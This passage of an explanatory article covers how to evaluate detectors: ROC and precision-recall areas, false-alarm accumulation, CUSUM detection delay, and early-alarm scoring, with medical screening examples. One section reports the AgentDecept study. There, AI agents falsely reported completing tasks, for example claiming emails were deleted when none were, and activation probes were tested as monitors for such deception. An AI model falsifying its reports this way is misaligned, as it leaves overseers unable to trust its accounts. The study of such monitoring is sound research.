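The simplest alternative is to report sensitivity at one stated false-positive rate, separately for each stage. This describes a detector that someone could run, but it ignores the rest of the curve. It can also be imprecise. With 300 non-cases, for example, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the three that score highest.

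### The dispute over precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that this curve represents performance more accurately when cases are rare, because precision falls as the base rate falls, and a ROC plot does not show this. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the area under the ROC curve for a similar reason.

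Richardson and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from a ROC curve. In their simulations, the same point on a ROC curve gave a precision of 87% with nine non-cases per case and 39% with 99. When the base rate changed, the area under the ROC curve stayed the same, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. A random detector's precision-recall area equals the base rate, so an area of 0.3 is worse than chance if half of the units are cases but far better than chance if 1 in 10,000 is. Subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall area, or dividing the area by it, did not make areas from different datasets comparable.

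McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make a different objection. They show that both areas are averages over the cases. Write *t* for a case's score, *FPR*(*t*) for the false-positive rate with the threshold at that score, *A*(*t*) for the share of all units scoring higher, and *b* for the base rate. Then

ROC area = 1 − mean of *FPR*(*t*)

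Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *b*) × mean of [*FPR*(*t*) / *A*(*t*)]

Dividing by *A*(*t*) gives more weight to false positives at the top of the ranking, where few units score higher. The precision-recall area therefore increases most when high-scoring cases move up the ranking, whereas the ROC area increases by the same amount each time a case overtakes a non-case. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which errors matter, and that rarity alone does not favour either. They found 424 papers that called the precision-recall area better for rare events, 167 of them without a citation. The others most often cited a source that recommends looking at the curve but does not say that its area is the better summary.

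An invented test set with ten cases and 10,000 non-cases shows which improvements in ranking raise each measure. In each row, one case moves up the ranking and the other nine stay where they are. The precision-recall area is the average of the precision values with the threshold set at each of the ten cases' scores.

| Improvement | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Sensitivity at 1% false-positive rate |
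|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked case: 4,000 non-cases above it instead of 5,000 | +0.0100 | +0.00005 | No change |
| Lowest-ranked case: 50 non-cases above it instead of 200 | +0.0015 | +0.012 | +10 points |
| Highest-ranked case: none above it instead of 10 | +0.0001 | +0.091 | No change |

The ROC area increases most with the first improvement, which is useless in practice because the case stays far below any workable threshold. The precision-recall area increases most with the last, which raises the score of a case the detector would have flagged anyway. Only the middle improvement turns a miss into a detection at a 1% false-positive rate, and faint early cases are the most likely to need it.

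McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for early cancer screening, where missed cases do serious harm and thresholds are likely to be low. That advice is sound if the programme can follow up the alarms that a low threshold produces. It often cannot when cases are rare and follow-up capacity is scarce, as in England. Richardson and colleagues are right that the precision-recall area is a poor way to compare results across datasets, and Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that users learn little from a ROC area about the alarms they will receive. For early cases, neither area is a good substitute for stage-specific sensitivity at a false-positive rate that users can manage.

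### A high area with few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception by AI agents, found a large gap between the two kinds of measure. Agents worked through 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task put some pressure on the agent, such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed authority. A language model then compared the agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Most of the deception was falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. One agent used up its search quota and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

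The team replayed recorded trajectories through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. Each trajectory's score was the highest the probe gave to any part of the agent's text. The combined detector in the table adds probes for concealment and equivocation, and raises an alarm if any of the three probes does.

| | Falsification probe | Combined detector |
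|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and other trajectories | 37 and 295 | 39 and 293 |
| ROC area | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Caught at 1% false-positive rate per turn | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Caught at 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| Caught at 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe had an area under the curve of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 deceptive trajectories at the strictest threshold and 21 at the next. The Wilson intervals are wide (9–34% and 41–71%), but a user who had seen only the area would be unlikely to expect either result. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a high area does not ensure high sensitivity under strict limits on false alarms. Their probes read the activations of a different model from the one that acted, so these results do not show how well a probe on the agent's own activations would work.

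The combined detector had only two more deceptive trajectories to find, but at 2% it caught 14 instead of 21. This is probably because the three probes share one allowance of false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold. Adding a probe for a rare kind of misconduct can therefore make a monitor catch fewer common cases.

### False alarms per step, per run and per day

*AgentDecept* counts detections per trajectory but false alarms per turn, meaning one step of the agent's work. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a long trajectory gives the probe many chances to raise an alarm. If each step has a false-alarm rate *f* and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

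1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step becomes a 15% chance of at least one false alarm over 16 steps, 39% over 50 and 87% over 200. To keep that chance at 1% for a 50-step run, the rate per step would have to be about 0.02%.

The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, the strictest threshold would flag about 15% of honest trajectories, and catching 18.9% of deceptive ones would be little better than chance. The probe's ROC area of 0.979 suggests that it did much better than that. An area of 0.979 means, by the formula from McDermott and colleagues, that the false-positive rate at the deceptive trajectories' scores averages 2.1%. Thirty of the 37 deceptive trajectories scored below the strictest threshold, and the false-positive rate at those scores is at least as high as at the threshold itself. The threshold therefore flagged at most 0.021 × 37/30,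 or 2.6%, of the other trajectories, assuming that the area refers to whole trajectories, as the counts beside it suggest. For the rate to be this low, the false alarms would have to be concentrated in a few runs, or the turns used for calibration would have to differ from those in the honest runs. The published results table does not include the false-alarm rate per trajectory, which would be needed to check this.

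False alarms at different steps of a run need not be independent. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the share of honest 50-step runs with at least one false alarm could be as low as 1%, if the same few runs set off the monitor at every step, or as high as 50%, if no run had more than one false alarm.

Breast screening data show how false positives accumulate over repeated tests. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* reports false-positive rates of 4.1% at the first mammogram and 1.4–2.2% at later ones. The cumulative risk over ten visits was 18.2%, but it would have been 34% if the visits were independent and all had the first visit's rate. The observed risk was 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% for the rest.

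Small differences in the false-positive rate per screen can become large differences in cumulative risk over a decade or two. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* cites a cumulative false-positive risk of 20% for ten two-yearly screens in Europe and 61% for ten years of annual screening in the United States. If the screens were independent, the risk per screen would be about 2% and 9%, respectively.

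The daily workload depends on how false alarms are distributed across runs, as well as on how many there are. A monitor that reads 1,000 honest runs of 50 steps each, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, raises 500 false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, they would fall in about 390 runs, but they could all fall in ten. Ten runs with 50 alarms each may take much less time to review than 390 separate runs. For continuous monitoring, engineers often state the average time to the first false alarm instead of a rate.

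### How reviewers' time sets the threshold

Suppose a monitor scores *N* runs a day and reviewers can check *R* alarms a day. When misconduct is rare, almost all alarms are false, so the highest false-positive rate that reviewers can handle is about *R*/*N*. The threshold is then the score that only this share of honest runs exceeds, provided new runs resemble those used to set it. This calculation does not depend on how many early cases score above the threshold.

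For the hypothetical monitor described above, with 10,000 runs a day and one alarm per flagged run, the results would be as follows.

| Alarms that reviewers can check per day | False-positive rate per run | Early cases caught | Advanced cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 14% | 82% |

Cutting the budget from 100 alarms to 10 makes the monitor miss about one in seven of the advanced cases it was catching, but nearly two thirds of the early ones. A manager who looked mainly at advanced cases could easily consider the reduction in alarms worthwhile.

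Colonoscopy capacity limits bowel screening in the same way. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government, considers a FIT threshold of 20 µg/g optimal but recommends moving to it gradually because capacity is limited, according to Cancer Research UK. England is now lowering its threshold from 120 to 80 µg/g. The committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for completing the change, which is being phased in so that screening centres can recruit staff.

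Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, estimated the annual effects of each threshold in England.

| Threshold (µg/g) | Positive tests | Follow-up procedures | Cancers found | High-risk polyps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 102,551 | 132,955 | 6,292 | 7,499 |
| 80 | 139,566 | 180,945 | 6,955 | 9,516 |
| 40 | 232,652 | 301,629 | 10,763 | 21,141 |
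| 20 | 393,667 | 510,382 | 12,088 | 28,369 |

The old English threshold of 120 misses 48% of the cancers and 74% of the high-risk polyps that a threshold of 20 would detect. Doctors can remove these polyps before they become cancer. At 120, every 1,000 follow-up colonoscopies find 47 cancers and 56 high-risk polyps. The additional colonoscopies needed at 20 would find only 15 cancers per 1,000, but 55 high-risk polyps. They look like a poor use of resources if judged by cancers alone, but are almost as productive for polyps as those done at 120.

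These estimates are rough. To predict what lower thresholds would find, Whyte and Sun relied on a pilot study in which a threshold of 20 detected only 73 cancers. They also applied the study's results for one class of precancerous growth to a somewhat different class.

When capacity for follow-up falls, the threshold has to rise. *Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs* calculated the effect of colonoscopy shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic on a programme with a threshold of 20. The threshold would have to rise to 25 if capacity were 90% of demand, and to 51 if it were 60%. Raising it to 25 would miss 2.7% of the cancers the programme had been finding, and 3.6% of cancers and high-risk lesions combined. A modest shortage can therefore reduce detections only slightly, because the results just above the threshold are the least likely to be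 real cases.

A programme can also vary its response with the score. A summary from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) describes a model in which a programme with a threshold of 20 would refer 7.8% of those screened for colonoscopy, too many for the available specialists. The researchers suggest using the FIT result to decide how soon a person is screened again, or which examination they have. Someone just below the threshold could then repeat the test after one year instead of two, which costs far less than a colonoscopy and provides another chance to detect a growing lesion.

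## Detection delay when the signal is weak

Many detectors monitor a stream of data, such as a patient's vital signs, the daily count of hepatitis cases or the calls on a telephone account. An event begins at an unknown time, called its onset. After each observation, the detector either raises an alarm or waits for more data. Waiting makes a weak event easier to distinguish from noise but gives the event more time to develop.

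Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot. The detector raised an alarm 60 observations later. With the threshold halved, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

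### Run length and delay

The average run length to a false alarm is the mean number of observations before the first alarm in a stream that contains no event. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per observation. The time to the first false alarm is usually close to exponentially distributed, so a detector with an average run length of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations and a 63% chance within the first 10,000. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes an alternative measure, the highest chance of a false alarm within any window of a given length, but treats average run length as acceptable when observations are independent.

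Expected delay is harder to define, because it can depend on when the event starts and on what the detector saw beforehand. There are three common definitions:

- The average criterion treats the onset as random, with a known distribution, and averages the delay over it.
- Pollak's criterion takes the onset time with the longest mean delay, given that no alarm came before it.
- Lorden's criterion also assumes the least favourable data before the onset. If *T* is the time of the alarm and *ν* the onset, it is the largest value of E[*T* − *ν* | data before *ν*] over all onsets and all histories, with alarms before the onset counted as zero delay.

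Gary Lorden, a Caltech mathematician, developed the last of these. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces his early research on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A worst case is useful because no practical detector is best for every onset time. A detector with a very low threshold for its first ten observations would do well on events that start immediately, but would need a higher threshold later to keep the same run length.

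Lorden's criterion never gives a shorter delay than Pollak's, and some statisticians consider it too pessimistic. In *Sequential change detection revisited*, Moustakides (2008) replies that the other two criteria assume an onset unrelated to the observed data. That assumption fails for an intruder who can read the same logs as the detector and waits until suspicion is low. Moustakides also warns that simulations with arbitrarily chosen onsets make the same assumption, and so favour detectors that rely on it.

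### The CUSUM algorithm

The standard detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It needs two probability densities for an observation *x*: *f*₀(*x*) before the onset and *f*₁(*x*) after it. For each new observation, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the log-likelihood ratio, *ℓ*(*x*) = ln[*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)], which is positive if the observation is more probable after the onset than before it.
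2. It adds this to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it would be negative: *W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*(*x*ₙ)), starting from *W*₀ = 0.
3. It raises an alarm if the total has reached a threshold *b*.

For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to *δ*, the log-likelihood ratio for an observation *x* is *δx* − *δ*²/2. Here is an invented example with *δ* = 1, a threshold of 3 and an onset at observation 4.

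| Observation | Value | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 (onset) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes four steps after the onset, although no single observation stands out. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that the event would first have to cancel.

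An older method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm only when a single observation is extreme enough. The probes in *AgentDecept* worked much the same way, because each trajectory's score was its highest value at any point. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change as it happens, but it ignores earlier observations, which matter most when the change is small.

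### How delay grows as the signal weakens

After the onset, the running total rises on average by the mean log-likelihood ratio per observation. This mean, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information each observation carries about the change. A threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired run length is high enough to achieve that run length, so

Delay ≈ ln(run length) / information per observation

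For the normal example, the information is *δ*²/2. With a run length of 10,000, whose logarithm is 9.21, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 9.21 / 0.5, or 18, observations to detect. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 9.21 / 0.03125, or 295, observations.

The approximation becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare, but it overstates the delay for weak signals at ordinary run lengths. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the classical exact formulas for a continuous signal:

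Run length = (2/*δ*²) × (e^*b* − *b* − 1)

Worst-case delay = (2/*δ*²) × (e^(−*b*) + *b* − 1)

Solving the first for *b* at a run length of 10,000 and putting the result into the second gives the last column below.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Information per observation | Delay, approximation | Delay, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 0.03125 | 295 | 153 |
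| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 | 5,640 |

A signal a quarter as strong takes about ten times as long to detect by the exact formula, and 16 times as long by the approximation. The approximation fails in the last row, where it exceeds the average time to a false alarm. The exact delay there is still more than half the run length, so the detector hardly responds to the event. The 60 observations in the example from Xie and colleagues were a lucky result, since the formulas give a worst-case average of about 230 for that shift and threshold.

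A better algorithm could not shorten these delays much. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reports that Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the smallest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, and that Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at any run length. The paper also reports that the exponentially weighted moving average, a popular alternative, takes 23% longer to detect a change in the mean even after tuning. This difference is small compared with the effect of a weaker signal. A Shewhart chart, which ignores past data, is far slower. With the same run length, it would need about 305 observations to detect the shift of 1 and 3,800 to detect the shift of 0.25.

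The optimal delays assume that the detector's designer knows how large the shift will be. In the normal case, CUSUM subtracts half the expected shift from each observation. Expecting a small shift makes the chart slower to detect large ones, and expecting a large shift makes it slower to detect small ones (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Overestimating the shift can add much more delay than underestimating it. With a run length of 10,000, a chart tuned to a shift of 1 would take about 520 observations to detect a shift of 0.25, instead of 153. A chart tuned to 0.25 would take about 26 to detect a shift of 1, instead of 15. If the purpose of monitoring is to catch early, faint events, it is usually better to tune the detector to them.

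Collecting more informative data can also shorten the delay. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* used simulated influenza epidemics to compare ways of identifying respiratory infections in health records. At any given rate of false alerts, a set of diagnostic codes adapted to the health system gave a shorter delay than a set designed for national use.

Some events end before a detector can gather enough evidence. Suppose an event lasts 50 observations and shifts the mean by 0.25. Even an analyst who knew exactly when it might start and waited for all 50 observations would catch only 29% of such events at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that minimising the average delay may be the wrong aim for short events, because an alarm after the event ends can be as bad as a miss. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*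 (2026) instead maximises the chance of an alarm within a set window after the onset, while keeping the run length above a required minimum.

### Why the mean delay misleads

The theory above assumes that monitoring continues until the detector raises an alarm. But some test cases end without an alarm, so they have no delay to measure. Many evaluations therefore average the delay over detected cases only, which can make the better detector look worse.

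Suppose detector A finds 50 of 100 cases, each after two steps. Detector B finds the same 50 after two steps and another 40 after twelve. B is never slower than A, but its mean delay is (50 × 2 + 40 × 12) / 90, or 6.4 steps, compared with 2 for A. If B's developer raised the threshold until B missed those 40 cases, its mean delay would fall to 2. This bias especially penalizes sensitivity to faint events, because detectors tend to find them late or not at all.

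Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, faced this problem when they tested algorithms on simulated hepatitis A outbreaks added to real case reports from Western Australia. They could calculate a time to detection only for detected outbreaks, so they added an "adjusted timeliness" that counts each missed outbreak as 28 days. If each miss counted as 28 steps here, A's mean delay would be 15 and B's 8.6. Any penalty above 12 steps ranks B first, but the size of B's advantage depends on the penalty. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* defines timeliness for detected outbreaks only. It compares algorithms at equal false-alarm rates and also measures sensitivity, so readers can at least see when a short mean delay comes with many misses.

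It is better to report the cumulative share detected by each delay:

Share detected by delay *d* = cases first flagged within *d* steps of onset / all cases

A curve of the share of cases detected by each step after onset keeps missed cases in the denominator without assigning them a made-up delay. Detector A reaches 50% at two steps and stays there, while detector B reaches 50% at two steps and 90% at twelve. Separate curves for each stage, at a stated false-alarm rate, show both how many early cases the detector finds and how quickly it finds them. An alarm before the onset, like most of those from the pattern-matching monitor in *StepShield*, should count as a false alarm, not an instant detection.

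If recording stops during an event before the detector raises an alarm, we can't know whether it would have caught the event. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, can estimate the detection-delay curve with these incomplete cases included, as long as the reason recording stopped is unrelated to the likely delay. An event recorded to its end without an alarm counts as a miss.

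The best unit for measuring delay depends on how the harm builds up. In simulations by Watkins and colleagues, about eight days after the second case, a typical small outbreak had reached its fourth case of about eight, and a typical large one its fifth of 16. An alarm at that point would come after about half the cases in the small outbreak but less than a third of those in the large one. One measure in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* is the share of an outbreak's cases that have occurred by the first alarm.

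### Activity-monitoring curves

A cumulative curve describes one threshold. In *Activity Monitoring*, Fawcett and Provost (1999) introduced the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which plots the expected time to detection against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* explains how to build one for disease outbreaks. For each threshold, researchers count the false alarms before an outbreak starts and the days from its start to the first alarm, average each over many outbreaks, and plot the two averages as a point. A curve closer to the bottom left is better.

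The exact formulas for CUSUM give an idealised curve for each strength of signal:

| False alarms per 100,000 observations | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 83 |
| 10 | 15 | 153 |
| 1 | 20 | 226 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold takes about five more observations when the signal is strong but about 70 more when it is weak. A single curve for a mixture of cases would not show this difference.

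The curve also depends on how researchers treat early alarms and missed events. The disease study sets the delay to zero if the first alarm came before the outbreak. Detection at lenient thresholds can then seem fast partly because the detector had already raised a false alarm, although the other axis counts that error. Missed events cause the same problem as before, so readers also need the sensitivity at each threshold.

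In the talk *Activity Monitoring*, Provost (2001) presented the record of a defrauded telephone account. The thief made three calls from Boston in just over five minutes one night, then a fourth call almost two days later. An alarm on the third call would come only one call before an alarm on the fourth, but about 44 hours earlier. Provost stressed that evaluators should count false alarms per unit of time and that the benefit of an alarm depends on when it comes, an idea behind the composite scores that reward early alarms.

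An alarm also has no effect until somebody responds to it. *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance* (Jiang, Cooper and Neill, 2009) therefore measures the delay up to when the user would start an investigation. If a health department acts only after two consecutive daily alerts, for example, the delay ends with the second alert.

### Early relative to what

Detection delay is the time from an event's onset to the alarm. A user may care more about lead time, the interval between the alarm and when someone would have recognised the event without it. A detector can have a short delay and still give no lead time if people recognise the event first.

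Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better when it starts promptly. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from a patient's electronic record every 20 minutes. Some of its inputs, including antibiotic orders, reflect what doctors already suspect, so a high score may mean only that a doctor has begun to treat the patient for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this problem in hospitals.

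The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Kamran and colleagues took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest excluded everything after the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which might mean that clinicians suspected sepsis. Sensitivity and predictive value are calculated at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

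| Predictions included | ROC area (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 (0.86–0.87) | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 (0.61–0.63) | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 (0.46–0.48) | 20% | 5% |

The three sensitivities are in effect points on a cumulative curve plotted against clinical milestones instead of steps. Only about a quarter of the patients the model eventually flagged had a high score before clinicians seemed to suspect anything. The predictive value at that point was about equal to the base rate, so an alert gave clinicians almost no information.

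These results do not prove that the model merely copies doctors. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less data. The median was 22 clinical orders before the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. The method also gives patients with sepsis less time to reach a high score. Half of them met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. This may be why the ROC area fell below 0.5, the value for random scores.

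To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. With the same change of cut-off, its ROC area fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's drop therefore probably reflects the harder task, and reliance on doctors' actions plausibly explains the rest.

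The result also depends on which medical order is taken as the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. The ROC area was 0.53 for predictions before a blood culture, 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, and 0.61 before fluids alone. A lactate test was the first sign in 47% of stays with sepsis, but doctors do not necessarily order one because they suspect sepsis. Even with the more lenient cut-offs, though, the ROC area was far below the model's 0.87.

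Another study used data from 2019 and 2020 to compare the Epic model with simpler checklists for sepsis. The model missed more true cases and was less timely, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Higher thresholds reduced false alarms but lengthened the delays, according to EHRIntelligence. It also reported that Epic had updated the model to version 2.0, so the Michigan figures are weak evidence about the current version. Responding to the Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Whether the model's alarms come early is a separate question.

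The official onset of sepsis may be too late a reference point for judging early detection. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3–8.8) before the patient met *Sepsis-3*, a widely used definition on which many prediction models are trained. An alarm four hours before the official onset would look early in most evaluations, but it would come three hours after these clinicians, on average, wanted to begin treatment. The study used only eight cases, and the clinicians may have chosen treatment sooner on paper than they would on a busy ward. However, doctors treating real patients in Michigan, where the definition of sepsis was different, also ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before patients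 met the criteria, and more than 11 hours before in a quarter of cases.

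## Scores that reward early alarms

Detection-delay curves are awkward to use for ranking dozens of detectors or tuning one automatically, so many benchmarks combine correctness and earliness into one number. Their designers have to decide how many false alarms count as much as one miss and how quickly an alarm loses value with delay. These choices become constants in a formula that few users examine.

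### The Numenta benchmark

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) consists of 58 data files, such as server loads and machine temperatures, and a scoring rule for detectors that read them point by point. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, introduced it because precision and recall give no credit for early alarms. They placed a window around each labelled anomaly and counted only the first alarm inside it. If *y* is the alarm's position, from −1 at the start of the window to 0 at the end, then

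Credit = 2 / (1 + e^(5*y*)) − 1

An alarm at the start of the window earns 0.99 points, one in the middle 0.85, one three quarters of the way through 0.55, and one at the very end 0. Under the standard weights, which *Latent Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Change Point Detection* (2022) lists, a missed window subtracts 1 point and a false alarm subtracts up to 0.11, with a smaller penalty shortly after a window. A miss therefore lowers the score as much as about nine false alarms at the full penalty. One alternative profile doubles the penalty for false alarms, and another doubles the penalty for misses. Lavin and Ahmad chose the standard weights so that a detector firing at random 10% of the time would average zero, and they called the other two profiles somewhat arbitrary. The total is rescaled so that a detector that raises no alarms scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

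The label sits at the centre of the window, so NAB rewards alarms that come before the labelled anomaly. This makes sense if faint warning signs precede the label, but it also rewards alarms that come early by chance. Each window's length is 10% of the file's length divided by the number of anomalies in the file. A file of 4,000 points with two anomalies has windows of 200 points, and adding 4,000 uneventful points would double them, although the events would be no less urgent. Lavin and Ahmad found that varying the 10% between 5% and 20% had little effect on the scores of the detectors they tested.

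*Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) cites an analysis in which the NAB score rewarded detectors too much for avoiding false positives and penalized them too little for low recall. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that ten false alarms in a cluster are penalized about as much as ten scattered ones, although a reviewer could dismiss the whole cluster at once.

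### Deadlines counted in messages

In the eRisk tasks, systems read people's social media posts in order and decide who is at risk of a condition such as depression. Losada and Crestani proposed the Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE) in 2016 to score such systems. It assigns a penalty for each person and averages the penalties, so a lower score is better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the pilot task's penalties, listed below for an alarm after *k* messages and a deadline of *o* messages.

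| | Person at risk | Person not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*)) | 0.13 |
| No alarm | 1 | 0 |

The penalty for a correct alarm is 0.05 three messages before the deadline, 0.5 at the deadline and 0.95 three messages after it. ERDE therefore treats a late detection as a miss. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) defends this by arguing that late detection of depression can have serious consequences. That supports penalising delay, but it is a poor reason to give no credit for finding someone late instead of never. The scoring also creates a bad incentive, because once the deadline has passed, a correct alarm does not lower the penalty and a wrong one adds 0.13. A system tuned to ERDE should then stop raising alarms, however strong the evidence becomes.

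The false-alarm penalty of 0.13 is the share of depressed people in the test set (52 of 401). With that penalty and a deadline of five messages, a system that flagged everyone after one message would have an average penalty of 0.115, better than the 0.130 for flagging nobody, though few clinics would prefer it.

A fixed deadline can also be impossible to meet. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) describes how the organisers of the 2017 task released each person's messages in ten equal chunks. Someone with 600 messages had 60 in the first chunk, already past the usual deadlines of 5 and 50 messages. The paper proposes a version of ERDE based on percentages. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests setting each person's deadline based on behaviour, because waiting may be reasonable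 while the signs are weak.

Sadeque, Xu and Bethard introduced latency-weighted F1 in 2018 as an alternative. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The new score multiplies it by a factor for speed:

Latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty)

Penalty after *k* messages = 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*k* − 1))) − 1

The penalty is zero for an alarm on the first message and approaches 1 as *k* grows. Users normally set *p* so that the penalty is one half at a typical person's number of messages. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) notes that the decline is gentler than ERDE's and that a perfect system scores 1. However, the median covers only detected cases. Almost half of these could be detected extremely late without lowering the score, and those cases are likely to be the ones with faint signals.

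### The sepsis utility

PhysioNet, which runs yearly contests in medical data analysis, asked entrants in 2019 to predict sepsis in intensive care. Each algorithm had to answer yes or no for every hour of a patient's stay. The organisers' utility function scores each answer, with a maximum reward of 1 and a maximum penalty of 2 (PhysioNet, 2019). For patients who develop sepsis, the score changes linearly between the hours in this table.

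| Hours from onset | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
| +3 | 0 | −2 |

Each hour of alarm subtracts 0.05 from the total if it falls more than 12 hours before the onset of sepsis or if the patient never develops sepsis. The total is then rescaled so that an algorithm that never raises an alarm scores 0 and the best possible algorithm scores 1.

An early alarm earns most of its extra score by staying on for more hours. An alarm that stays on from 12 hours before onset to three hours after gains 17.5 points over silence, enough to offset the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms. An alarm that starts at onset gains 7.3 points. But an algorithm that raises a single alarm six hours before onset, the best possible moment, and then falls silent gains only 1 point, although a doctor who acted on it might have saved the patient. The utility is therefore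 better suited to a display that staff check every hour than to an alert they answer once.

Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, explain that a hospital can change the values to match its own priorities. They tested the final entries on patients from three hospital systems, two of which had supplied training data. At those two, an algorithm's rank by utility was similar to its rank by ROC area (correlations of 0.79 and 0.84). At the third, which had supplied none, the two ranks were almost unrelated (0.05), and an algorithm's utility was also unrelated to its utility at the other two systems.

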